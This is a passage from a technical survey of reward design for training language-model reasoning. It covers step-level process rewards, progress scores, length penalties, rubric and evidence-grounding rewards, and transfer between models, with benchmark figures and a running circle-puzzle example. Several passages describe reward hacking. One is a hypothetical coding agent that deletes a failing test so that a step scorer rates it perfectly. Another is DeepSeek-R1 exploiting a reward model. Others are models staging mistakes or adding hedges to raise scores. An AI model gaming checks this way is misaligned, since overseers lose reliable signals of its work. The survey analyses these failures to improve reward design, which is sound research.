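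| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers in best-of-8 selection | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model acting as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders, so a developer who looked only at selection would have picked the labels that were worst at identifying bad steps. The three models scored close together on selection, and all scored below a simple majority vote, which reached 66.2%. They differed widely in finding errors, where the human labels did best with less than a third of the data.

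Continuation labels also mark some good steps as wrong, because on hard problems the completer often fails even after a good step. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the model trained on these labels found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and accepted only 54.4% of sound ones. *SCAN* (2025), a method for training on such noisy labels, attributes the noise mainly to the completer's limitations. A stronger completer should mislabel fewer good steps, but it wouldn't fix the label on the doubling step, because a completer that corrects the mistake and derives the formula also arrives at 16.

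ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that, like the doubling solution, have right answers but flawed steps. Zhang and colleagues trained a process reward model on the Math-Shepherd data, and it found the error in 3.8% of these solutions, averaged over the benchmark's four parts. A model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so in practice these models were often scoring the answer rather than the steps.

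Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger set filtered the same way found the error in 53.9% of the solutions with right answers but flawed steps. It scored 73.5 on the whole benchmark, compared with 61.2 for the judge used in the filtering.

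The filter would discard the doubling solution, because a good judge puts the error at the second step and the continuations indicate none. The model therefore has to learn from false steps that led to wrong answers and apply that to false steps that didn't. The 53.9% figure suggests that it often can.

### Scoring progress

By 2024, automatic step scores had improved reinforcement learning by only 1% to 2% over outcome rewards, according to Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*. They argued that developers were rewarding the wrong quantity. A step can have a high chance of success after it merely because the earlier steps were good, so they proposed to score the change:

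progress of step h = Q(after step h) − Q(after step h − 1)

Q is the probability that a model, called the prover, reaches the right answer by continuing from a given point in the solution. A step that only restates the question makes no progress, although Q may be high after it. When Q itself was the reward and the prover was strong, the trained model only rephrased the questions and never solved them. The full reward adds the progress score, multiplied by a constant, to the usual outcome signal.

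Setlur and colleagues use a separate model as the prover because rewarding the trained model's own progress would lead to the same policy as outcome rewards alone. The standard update already measures this progress by comparing the success of each step with the model's average success from the same point.

The prover's strength matters too. Suppose a step raises the trained model's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the same model K attempts and keep the best, so that its chance of success is

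1 − (1 − p)^K

where p is the chance for one attempt. With K = 4, the step raises the prover's chance from 0.34 to 0.76, and the progress score is 0.42, about twice the original difference. With K = 32, the chance goes from 0.97 to almost 1, and the score is only 0.03. A very strong prover succeeds from nearly anywhere, so it can't tell good steps from bad ones. A very weak prover fails from nearly anywhere, with the same result. Setlur and colleagues also prove that the prover must not disagree too much with the trained model about which steps help.

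In reinforcement learning with two of Google's Gemma models, progress scores raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards and matched their accuracy with about a sixth of the training data. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both itself and the 9-billion-parameter model. Progress scores can also reinforce useful early steps in an attempt that fails overall. The trained model, together with a search guided by the scores, solved some hard problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

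The doubling step would earn a bonus under this scheme. Suppose the prover has written down the known counts and, like the sixteen rollouts earlier, gets the five-point question right 75% of the time. After "each new point doubles the count," it answers 16 every time, so the false step scores +0.25. On the six-point question, where only the derivation leads to the right answer, the same step lowers the prover's chance of success from 0.375 to 0, so it scores −0.375.

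Adding up the scores doesn't separate the two solvers. Each intermediate value of Q appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is the final result minus the starting chance. For both doubling and deriving, that is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Progress scores change which steps get the credit for a right answer. Setlur and colleagues would not see this as a flaw, because they don't think step scoring should aim at correct steps. They argue that a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps while looking for a solution, and that what matters is whether it finds one. Their gains are good evidence that step scores can speed up training for right answers, but little evidence about whether the reasoning is sound.

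### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Continuation labels take a lot of computation. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires generating 80 continuations. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that the whole procedure takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. They found a way to get step scores directly from an outcome reward model.

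Their method uses two copies of a language model. The reference copy never changes. Training adjusts the other copy until the following score predicts whether a solution y has the right answer:

r(y) = β × log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference copy give to the text of the solution, and β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over tokens, and the score of a step is the part of the sum that comes from that step's tokens. If the trained copy gives the text of a step ten times the probability that the reference copy does, the step scores 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12. If it gives the text a tenth of the probability, the step scores about −0.12.

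Yuan and colleagues prove that these scores have a meaning. The sum of the scores up to step t equals

q_t = β × log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where E is the average over all the ways in which the reference model could complete the solution. Taking the exponential of r(y)/β turns the score back into a ratio of probabilities, and averaging that ratio over all completions leaves the ratio for the text so far. The result always lies between the average and the maximum of the final scores, which correspond to the soft and hard labels. So the method estimates much the same thing as continuations do, without generating any.

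However, this equation holds for any two language models, whether or not the training went well. It ties the step scores to the learned score r(y), but does not guarantee that r(y) is right about a new solution. Even so, the method beat a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd in best-of-N selection with a fraction of the compute, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further improvement.

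*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a method called PRIME. During training, the scoring model keeps learning from new rollouts and their checked answers, so it can keep up with changes in the model it scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME also drops problems on which all rollouts succeed or all fail. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRIME improved results on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% on average. That improvement is relative to the model before reinforcement learning, so it includes whatever the outcome reward would have achieved alone.

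Zhang and colleagues tested two process reward models from the PRIME project and found that these scores were poor at finding errors. Both models accepted fewer than half of the sound solutions in every part of ProcessBench. When a flawed solution reached the right answer, they found the error only 23.5% and 27.4% of the time. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that such scores may depend on superficial features of the wording and get worse on unfamiliar material.

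Outcome labels have one potential advantage over continuations in the circle puzzle. The doubling solution counts as correct, which raises the score of its wording. But the scoring model also learns from thousands of other problems, and if extrapolating from four cases usually led to wrong answers there, it could learn to give the step a lower score here too. Continuations on the five-point question could never show that the step is unreliable. Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained reward model suggests that such learning is possible, because it agreed with human judgments of steps more often than with actual outcomes.

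### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

DeepSeek used a process reward model in *DeepSeekMath* but abandoned the approach early in its work on R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, records the reasons. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. According to DeepSeek's developers, a learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking," and repeatedly retraining it takes extra resources.

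Steps were easy to identify in the older experiments because Lightman and colleagues had trained their model to put each one on its own line. They are harder to define in the long traces of newer models, which contain false starts, doubts and returns to earlier ideas. If a model tries doubling, tests it on six points and rejects it, labelling the doubling sentence "incorrect" would punish a useful experiment. Liu and colleagues describe several ways to divide a trace, such as merging neighbouring steps, splitting it according to the model's confidence, or giving every token its own value. None of these methods determines how to label an error that the model later corrects.

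Zhang and colleagues' results support the objection about judging steps, at least for automatic labels of that period. Language models have since become much better at mathematics, which should make them better at judging steps, so this objection may have weakened.

The claim about reward hacking is too strong. The Math-Shepherd and Setlur experiments both improved accuracy by training against learned step scores, though with small models. *DeepSeek-R1* does report reward hacking, but with a reward model that scored whole responses for helpfulness. The model being trained learned to exploit it, and its performance on complex reasoning suffered. Step scores give a model more chances to exploit a scoring error, especially if the method adds them up, which is why some later methods let the lowest-scoring step determine the reward.

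### Step scores in 2026, including for agents

Liu and colleagues find that step scores are often better than outcome scores for choosing among solutions or guiding a search, if the step labels are reliable. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, so some recent methods give step scores a smaller role there.

*P2S*, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, uses step scores only as a fallback. Its method is for questions in fields such as medicine where answers are free text. If any rollout in a group succeeds, the outcome alone determines the rewards. If all of them fail, outcome rewards would give the model nothing to learn from, so the method scores the steps instead. The model is first given the correct answer and writes several chains of reasoning towards it, and the method keeps the one that makes the correct answer most likely. It then rewards each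 step of a failed rollout for making some later part of this reference reasoning more probable.

Zhong and colleagues report better results than their baselines on reading comprehension and medical questions. But the method has no effect on right answers with bad reasoning, because it turns off the step scores as soon as one rollout succeeds. The reference reasoning may also be unsound, since the model writes it with access to the answer and the method selects it only for its strong connection to that answer. For the circle puzzle, the method might well select reasoning that uses doubling.

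Steps are easier to define for AI agents, which take actions such as running a program or searching the web. Each action, or each turn of a conversation, is a natural unit. But judging a step is harder. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that, unlike in mathematics, there is often no clear fact about whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate its value from the final outcome. *AgentRM* (2025) does this with the same log-ratio formula as PRIME. It samples 16 attempts at each training task and trains the scoring model to predict how much of the task each attempt completed. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) applies the idea to whole turns in a conversation, partly because scores for single tokens often generalise poorly.

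These estimates have the same weakness as the label on the doubling step. A coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the one test that fails. Every continuation from that point would pass, so the deletion would get a perfect score for both usefulness and progress, even though a careful engineer reading the log would reject it immediately.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes to check steps with ordinary code instead of a learned model. Each step calls a component that has a contract specifying its input and output types, and a program checks that the step followed the contract. This check needs no step labels and makes no predictions, so it avoids the errors of a learned judge. But it can only test what the contract specifies. If the contract for the six-point question requires a positive whole number, 32 passes even though the correct answer is 31.

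## Scoring efficiency and use of evidence

Some faults in reasoning are visible only when the steps are read together. A model can check the same sum five times, correctly each time, or build a conclusion from true statements while ignoring half the facts in the question. Developers who want to reward efficiency or good use of evidence therefore usually score the reasoning trace as a whole.

### Charging for length

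The simplest efficiency score subtracts a charge for length from the outcome reward:

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the penalty subtracted for each token. If λ is 0.0001, a right answer scores 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.70 after 3,000.

The group-relative update can magnify even a tiny length penalty. Suppose all sixteen rollouts solve a problem, eight of them in 1,000 tokens and eight in 1,200. The rewards are 0.90 and 0.88, with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A penalty a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the differences. On problems that the model always fails, the update reinforces the shortest failures. Developers can prevent this by penalizing length only in correct answers.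 They can also skip the division by the standard deviation, so that a small penalty has only a small effect on the update.

A length penalty also favours shortcuts. Suppose that doubling takes 50 tokens in the circle puzzle, deriving the formula takes 400, and a wrong answer takes 50. With the earlier mix of six derivations, six doublings and four wrong answers, deriving has an advantage of 0.54 and doubling has 0.62. Once all the answers are correct, an outcome reward alone provides no further training signal, but the length penalty still does. If half the rollouts derive and half double, their advantages are −1 and +1 respectively, so the model gradually unlearns the derivation.

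### When more thinking is worth its cost

The theory of rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991, gives a rule for when to stop thinking. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, apply it to language models. The value of a computation is what it is expected to add to the decision, minus its cost:

value of computation = expected value of the best choice afterwards − value of the best choice now − cost

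An agent should continue only while some further computation has a positive net value. Suppose a model has a 0.80 chance of answering correctly, and another 500 tokens would raise it to 0.83 but carry a penalty of 0.05. Their net value is 0.83 − 0.80 − 0.05 = −0.02, so the model should stop. On a harder problem, another 500 tokens might raise the chance from 0.30 to 0.50. With the same penalty, their net value would be 0.15, so the model should continue.

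In principle, a length penalty already trains a model to stop reasoning at the right point, because the expected reward is the chance of success minus the penalty for the tokens used. But each rollout shows only one length and one result, so the training signal is noisy.

A model that looks only one computation ahead can also stop too early. For example, setting up an equation may not improve its chances of a correct answer until it has also solved the equation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a more general version of the theory, which treats thinking as a sequence of decisions. The aim is to maximise the reward from the final choice minus a penalty for each computation that led to it.

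De Sabbata and colleagues turned the idea into a training reward, for which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the formula:

reward = log P(correct answer | question, trace) − log P(correct answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

The reward is the increase in ln P minus a penalty of γ per token, where P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. If γ is 0.001 and a 500-token trace raises P from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 1.39 − 0.50 = 0.89. If the same trace raises P only from 0.90 to 0.95, the reward is −0.45. Models trained with this reward learned to write shorter traces for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems.

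Because the reward is logarithmic, an attempt can earn a lot even if the correct answer remains very unlikely. Raising that answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 earns 2.30 before deductions, more than raising it from 0.2 to 0.8. The reward also depends only on how well the trace predicts the correct answer, so the trace "each new point doubles the count" would score very well on the five-point question.

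*NOVER* (2025), a training method for tasks without an automatic checker, scores a trace's efficiency by comparing it with the others in its group instead of penalizing each token. The efficiency reward is the share of those other traces that are both longer and worse at predicting the reference answer. A trace therefore gets no credit for being shorter than one that predicts the answer better. Few traces earn this reward early in training, so *NOVER* combines it with a separate reward for predicting the answer.

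Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, consider how early a trace makes progress. They divide it into several episodes and use cumulative regret, a running total of how far the model falls short of the best achievable performance. Imagine two traces of four episodes each, and suppose we could make the model answer after every episode. In one trace its chances of success are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and in the other they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Compared with a solver who is always right, the regrets are

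early progress: 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.4

late progress: 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.5

The two get the same outcome reward if both end with the right answer. Qu and colleagues keep the usual reward for the final answer and add a bonus during the trace that encourages lower regret. They report that leading models of the time did not minimise regret. This approach discourages checking less than a length penalty does, because text written after the chance of success has reached 1 adds no regret. It is no better at detecting shortcuts, since doubling gets to 16 almost at once.

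### When a length charge removes useful checks

A length penalty discourages checks that seldom change the answer. Suppose a model solves 97% of problems, and a 500-token check would catch all its errors. The check raises the average reward for correct answers by 0.03 but adds a length penalty of 0.05, so training discourages it. That may be sensible for quiz questions. If the answer were a drug dose, and avoiding an error were ten times as valuable, the check would raise the reward by 0.30, which is more than the penalty. A model trained on quiz questions may still skip the check when it calculates the dose.

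Some valuable checks don't improve the answer. A solver who is unsure about doubling could count the regions for six points, find 31 instead of the 32 that doubling predicts, and switch to the formula. The answer to the five-point question would still be 16, so a length penalty would only lower the solver's reward and discourage the check that showed doubling was wrong. Shorter traces may also leave a human overseer with less to inspect.

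*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about which kinds of extra text help. The researchers collected 3,376 traces from two DeepSeek models on four programming tasks. Three judge models labelled each trace valid or invalid, and people decided the unclear cases. For the larger model, invalid traces averaged 6,609 tokens and valid ones 3,690. Hard problems may explain some of the difference, because they can lead to both long traces and mistakes. The labels may explain some of it too, since the researchers' idea of an invalid trace included "unnecessary reasoning detours".

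The order of the model's activities is more informative than the length of its trace. When the smaller model wrote code, 46.6% of its valid traces contained a passage that went from verification to planning the implementation and back, compared with 19.6% of its invalid traces. Alternating between recalling knowledge and redesigning the solution occurred in 56.4% of invalid traces but only 15.9% of valid ones.

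Yin and colleagues then built a program that detected such unproductive patterns and made the model stop and answer. It saved between 30% and 69% of the tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. For each thousand tokens saved, accuracy fell by about 0.26 points when GLM-5.1 wrote code and by about 6.6 points, roughly 25 times as much, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed bugs. A single penalty per token can't suit both cases. A model trained with a length penalty might also omit different text than this program did.

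Advice drawn from the same patterns worked better. When the researchers added it to the prompt, accuracy rose in all sixteen combinations of model and task, though output grew in some and shrank in others. The larger DeepSeek model's success rate at debugging rose from 88.8% to 94.6% while its output grew from 4,500 to 6,600 tokens. GLM-5.1 wrote slightly more accurate code while its output shrank from 16,500 to 12,900 tokens. So it seems better to discourage particular kinds of wasted effort than to discourage length itself.

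### Judging how a trace is organised

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, try to do this with a scheme called ME², short for macro and micro, efficiency and effectiveness. At the macro level, an efficient trace opens new lines of thought only when needed and doesn't keep returning to finished ones, while an effective trace stays on the problem and takes no illogical shortcuts. At the micro level, an efficient step does something definite without repetition, and an effective step is valid and justified.

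To show the large-scale structure of each trace, the method turns it into a graph. A program splits the text into steps, and a language model links each step to the earlier steps it builds on. The graph can branch where the trace contains several approaches and merge where it combines their results. The language model then summarises the parts of the graph for the large-scale comparison. For the small-scale comparison, it reads the steps on the main path to the answer.

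The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compares two traces at a time on the four criteria and then picks an overall winner. It sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers keep only pairs with a consistent winner. Both traces in every pair have correct answers, so the preference can't simply reflect correctness. About 103,000 such pairs were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter Thinking Reward Model. It gives each trace a score r, and training fits the scores to

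P(trace a beats trace b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

On pairs held back from training, the Thinking Reward Model agreed with the labels from the judge, DeepSeek, 88.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an Alibaba process reward model that scores steps, agreed 46.3% of the time, about chance. A reward model can therefore be good at finding wrong steps and still be a poor measure of how well a trace is organised. The test measures agreement with DeepSeek's labels, though, which the Thinking Reward Model was trained to predict.

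The Thinking Reward Model was also useful for choosing among solutions. Qwen3-8B scored 44.7% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, and 64.0% when the reward model picked the best of sixteen attempts, although the reward model had never trained on a wrong answer. The gain of 19.3 points is about six problems out of thirty. Taking the most common of the sixteen answers would probably have produced some of that gain over a single attempt.

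For reinforcement learning, the thinking score changes the reward only when the answer is correct:

reward = correctness × (1 − α + α × S)

S is the thinking score mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets a reward between 0.8 and 1. The researchers compared this method with training on correctness alone, and with the same formula using scores from ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a reward model that scores steps. The table shows average accuracy on five science and general reasoning benchmarks, then on five mathematics benchmarks.

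| Model trained | Before training | Correctness only | With ReasonFlux scores | With thinking scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.4% / 14.6% | 17.3% / 32.5% | 17.5% / 33.3% | 19.4% / 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.3% / 34.5% | 27.9% / 44.0% | 30.1% / 44.5% | 31.1% / 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.2% / 16.3% | 27.9% / 20.4% | 29.8% / 23.2% | 31.8% / 24.2% |

Training with thinking scores as well as correctness added 2 to 4 points over correctness alone for a Llama model and two Qwen models. The scores increased computing time by only about 11% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The judge combined efficiency and effectiveness into one preference, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. DeepSeek-V3.2 also preferred the reasoning of the models trained with thinking scores, but its own preferences had shaped those scores.

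Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that their reward preserves the optimal policies of the plain outcome reward, but an imperfect model can still lose accuracy. For example, reasoning that is right 80% of the time and always gets the top thinking score earns 0.80 on average, more than the 0.72 earned by reasoning that is right 90% of the time but always gets the bottom score.

Hindsight may also bias the judge. ME² permits selective verification and penalizes redundant rechecks, but the judge is given only traces with correct answers. In these traces, a check that found no error looks redundant, even though the solver could not have known the result beforehand. If the judge often mistakes useful checks for redundant ones, the reward will discourage some of the same checks that a length penalty would.

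### Rubrics and scores for grounding

Developers can reward the use of evidence with a rubric. A person or a language model writes the criteria and gives each one a weight, and a judge marks how well the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted average of the marks:

rubric reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here s_k is the mark on criterion k, from 0 to 1, and w_k is its weight. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) includes a question in which Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily. The model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A rubric might give two points for explaining why he was looking into the fountain, one for explaining the whistling, and one for giving a good reason to reject the other option. A trace that does everything except reject the other option scores 0.75.

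These criteria, like the marking schemes that Gemini wrote for Mang and colleagues, are each specific to one problem. A general criterion, such as "the conclusion follows from the evidence cited", works for any problem but leaves more for the judge to decide, and the judge may decide wrongly. With either kind, a response can earn enough points on easy criteria to offset a fatal error. Developers can prevent this by giving no reward unless the response meets the essential criteria.

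Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, use general qualities and measure each one differently. Their Dimension-level Reward Model computes

score = 0.1 × confidence + 0.2 × relevance + 0.7 × coherence

after putting the three parts on a common scale within each group of responses. Confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. It is the average log-probability of the tokens in the trace plus the total log-probability of those in the answer. For relevance, a smaller model rates whether the trace follows from the question, how closely it relates to any documents supplied, and whether it supports the answer. For coherence, a 70-billion-parameter reward model rates the consistency and quality of the writing. The researchers chose the weights by trying different combinations on a validation set. None of this requires knowing the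 correct answer.

Coherence accounts for nearly all of the accuracy gained by using the three scores. On a set of preference questions, choosing among responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by coherence alone gave the right answer 78.55% of the time, compared with 78.57% using all three scores and 67.2% choosing at random. Choosing by confidence alone lowered accuracy for all three models tested.

The researchers took twenty responses to each question and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one. On questions that require combining facts from retrieved documents, this raised Llama's accuracy from 31.2% to 39.9%, while training on randomly chosen pairs of a right and a wrong answer raised it to 35.8%. On the MATH-500 set, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 48.4% with the new scores and to 43.4% with random pairs. The comparison somewhat favours the new scores, because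 the highest- and lowest-scoring of twenty responses differ more than random pairs do.

One result makes it doubtful that the model was mainly learning to use evidence. Training with the scores still brought MATH-500 accuracy to 48.4% when both responses in each pair had wrong answers. The model evidently learned something useful about writing out its reasoning, but much of that may have come from the large reward model's general preferences. Scores and correct answers seem to complement each other, at least for Llama. In reinforcement learning, Llama reached 45.4% on MATH-500 with both, compared with 40.8% with correctness alone and 38.0% with the scores alone.

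The relevance score has a weight of 0.2, and only one part of it measures how closely the trace's content relates to the supplied documents. A trace could quote a document, ignore what it implies, and still score well on that part. The coherence model also receives the documents, but it rates the text's logic and quality in general, with no separate score for the use of evidence.

### Rewarding the path from evidence to conclusion

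Models sometimes find the right fact and then fail to use it. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the correct answer to a factual question appeared in either the trace or the final response but not both. For Qwen3-8B, this happened 9.9% of the time on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions. In many of its errors, the model considered the correct answer early and then discarded it.

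MR-ALIGN tries to reduce this gap by changing the order in which a model does things. The researchers collected 4,830 traces in which reasoning led to a right answer that the model had missed when answering directly. They also collected 2,143 in which reasoning had spoiled an answer it would otherwise have got right. Language models labelled each passage with one or two of fifteen moves, such as retrieval, comparison, backtracking and synthesis. The researchers then estimated how often each move follows each other move, and gave every passage a weight:

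w = P(this move | previous move, in traces of the same kind) / P(this move | previous move, in all traces)

"Kind" here means helpful or harmful. If synthesis follows retrieval 30% of the time in helpful traces and 20% of the time overall, that transition gets a weight of 1.5 for helpful traces. Upper and lower limits keep rare transitions from getting extreme weights.

The weights enter a score like the log-ratio that Yuan and colleagues used for steps:

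score = Σ w_t × log [π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)] + log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]

The sum runs over the trace, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a fixed copy of the original model. Training raises the scores of helpful traces and lowers the scores of harmful ones, so it most affects transitions that are typical of one kind or the other.

This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on NQ-Open from 34.1% to 37.3% and reduced the gap from 9.9% to 7.2%. Without the transition weights, accuracy reached 35.5% and the gap fell to 8.7%, so the weights seem to have helped a little. The method is sensitive to its settings. When the researchers increased the emphasis on harmful traces from 1.5 to 2.0, accuracy fell to 31.7%, below the untrained model's.

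Evidence made a much larger difference. Giving the untrained model web search results raised its accuracy to 62.8%, and MR-ALIGN added only 1.4 points to that. The weights depend only on the labels for the moves, not on whether a retrieved fact is true.

The CEDAR-GRPO method of Salimi and colleagues rewards the treatment of evidence more directly. It concerns abduction, or inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor works back from symptoms to a disease. The researchers considered seven measures of abductive reasoning and rated how widely each one applied and how easily a model could raise it without reasoning better. They decided against rewarding backtracking, because a model could stage mistakes and correct them, and against rewarding expressions of uncertainty, because it could simply add hedges. They kept evidence coverage and the direction of the reasoning:

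reward = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

To score coverage, the judge model gpt-oss-120b lists the details in the question and computes the share that the trace explicitly connects to its explanation. The direction score is 1 if the reasoning in the trace goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it starts from an assumed explanation and then checks it against the evidence, and 0.5 if it does some of both.

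Salimi and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,400 examples and tested them on eleven other tasks. Every model scored higher on every task with the full reward than with the same training on correctness alone, by 2.7 points on average. Each task had only 250 to 400 questions, so chance could explain many of the individual differences, but it is unlikely to explain improvements in all 44 comparisons. The most striking gain over an untrained model was 30.8 points, on murder mysteries, but training on correctness alone produced 30.0 of those points.

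Adding either evidence measure alone improved accuracy only slightly. For Qwen3-4B, training on correctness alone raised average accuracy by 5.9 points. The gain was 6.4 points with coverage added, 6.3 with direction added, and 8.2 with both. But correctness made up half the reward when one measure was added and only a third when both were, so these versions differ in the weight on correctness as well as the number of measures.

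The fountain question shows how a trace can score well on coverage and direction and still be wrong. In Salimi and colleagues' example, a model trained only on correctness produces a trace in which the fountain acted as a mirror, and Brad whistled because he was pleased to see a shooting star reflected in it. This explains both observations and goes from evidence to explanation, so it should get close to full marks on both measures. It would then receive a reward of about 0.67 despite its wrong answer, while a trace that only gives the right answer would receive 0.33. The wrong answer would receive nothing under the gated formula for the Thinking Reward Model.

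The direction score may also penalise good reasoning. Assuming an explanation and checking what it predicts is a standard way to test a hypothesis, and detectives and doctors use it to rule out alternatives. Salimi and colleagues count "if B were true we would see Y, but we do not" as a valid elimination in another of their measures. Coverage can also conflict with efficiency, because the judge is instructed to list even peripheral details, many of which a good solver of a murder mystery ignores.

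As measured by a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, one model covered 52.9% of the details in the test questions after training that rewarded its reasoning, up from 33.1% before training and compared with 39.1% after training on correctness alone. The model also considered and eliminated more alternatives, although it wasn't directly rewarded for this. These are counts per trace, so longer traces could have raised them. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that using language models both to reward and to evaluate the reasoning is potentially circular, and they recommend human checks.

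### Mentioning evidence and depending on it

A trace can mention evidence that the answer doesn't depend on, meaning that different evidence would have led to the same answer. For example, a model could decide on an answer first and then write a trace that connects every detail to it. None of the scores above involves changing the evidence, so they measure dependence indirectly at best.

A researcher can test whether a model's conclusion depends on a piece of evidence by changing the evidence and checking whether the conclusion changes. In the fountain question, "gazing in the fountain" could become "gazing at the night sky", which makes the shooting star the better answer. As a control, the researcher would change something irrelevant, such as "whistling happily" to "humming happily". Suppose a model picks the penny in 15 of 16 attempts at the original question, in 3 of 16 after the relevant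 change, and in 14 of 16 after the irrelevant one. The relevant change reduced the share of penny answers by 75 percentage points and the control reduced it by about 6, so the model's answer clearly depends on where Brad was looking.

Removing evidence is easier than replacing it, because nobody has to work out what the new answer should be, but the result is harder to interpret. If two clues each settle a question, removing either one leaves the answer the same even when the model used both, so the researcher would have to remove them together as well as separately. A model may also have learned a fact so well in training that it doesn't need the document that states it. Replacing that document with a false one then tests whether the model follows the document over what it learned in training, rather than whether it used the original document.

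Even when the answer changes as it should, the evidence may have affected it in a way the trace doesn't describe. To test the trace itself, the researcher can keep the question the same, change the sentence in the trace that reports the evidence, and let the model continue from there. If the model still reaches its original answer, that sentence probably had little effect on it.

An answer can also depend on the evidence without following from it. In Ren and colleagues' thallium problem, the model stopped at the first salt it remembered that matched the percentage. If the percentage were 77% instead of 81%, the correct answer would be thallium nitrate. A model that tries remembered salts until one fits would probably find it, so its answer would change correctly with the percentage. It would still have no grounds for ruling out the compounds it hadn't tried.

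## Rewarding and testing reasoning that transfers

Researchers can test reasoning without asking a judge's opinion by changing a question and checking whether the answer changes with it. They have built training rewards on similar tests, often to encourage what they call "transfer". The word can mean that reasoning transfers between models, so that a second model can complete a half-finished solution, or between problems, so that the method still works on a changed question. The doubling solution to the circle puzzle transfers very well between models but fails when the number of points goes from five to six.

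### Handing a half-finished trace to another model

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward transfer between models. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Transferable Reward (RLTR), starts from the thought that sound reasoning should be useful to someone other than its author. The model in training, called the generator, writes a complete trace and answer. A program picks a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through the text and discards everything after it. A smaller model, the receiver, then gets the question and the remaining text, and continues to an answer of its own. Training never changes the receiver. The generator's reward is

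reward = 0.1 × A + 1.0 × T + format reward

where A is 1 if the generator's own answer is correct, T is 1 if the receiver's answer is correct, and both are otherwise 0. The format reward encourages well-formed output.

With these weights, most of the reward depends on whether the receiver answers correctly. Leaving the format aside, a rollout earns 0.1 if its own answer is right but the receiver's is wrong, and 1.0 if its own answer is wrong but the receiver's is right. Some receivers would solve the problem without help, but the group-relative update largely cancels this out because it compares rollouts on the same problem, where the receiver's unaided ability is the same. The receiver continues each trace only once, so every score also depends on chance.

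In the main experiment, the generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the receiver was the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model. Lee and colleagues trained on 3,000 problems from the MATH benchmark and compared RLTR with an outcome reward on the same problems. The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt, then of a majority vote among 64 attempts.

| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward | RLTR |
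|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0% / 82.6% | 76.2% / 82.2% | 77.0% / 84.2% |
| GSM8K (primary-school problems) | 89.1% / 93.3% | 89.4% / 92.9% | 92.0% / 94.2% |
| 2024 AIME | 9.8% / 16.7% | 11.6% / 18.9% | 14.8% / 21.1% |
| 2023 AMC | 46.2% / 60.8% | 52.8% / 61.7% | 53.5% / 67.5% |

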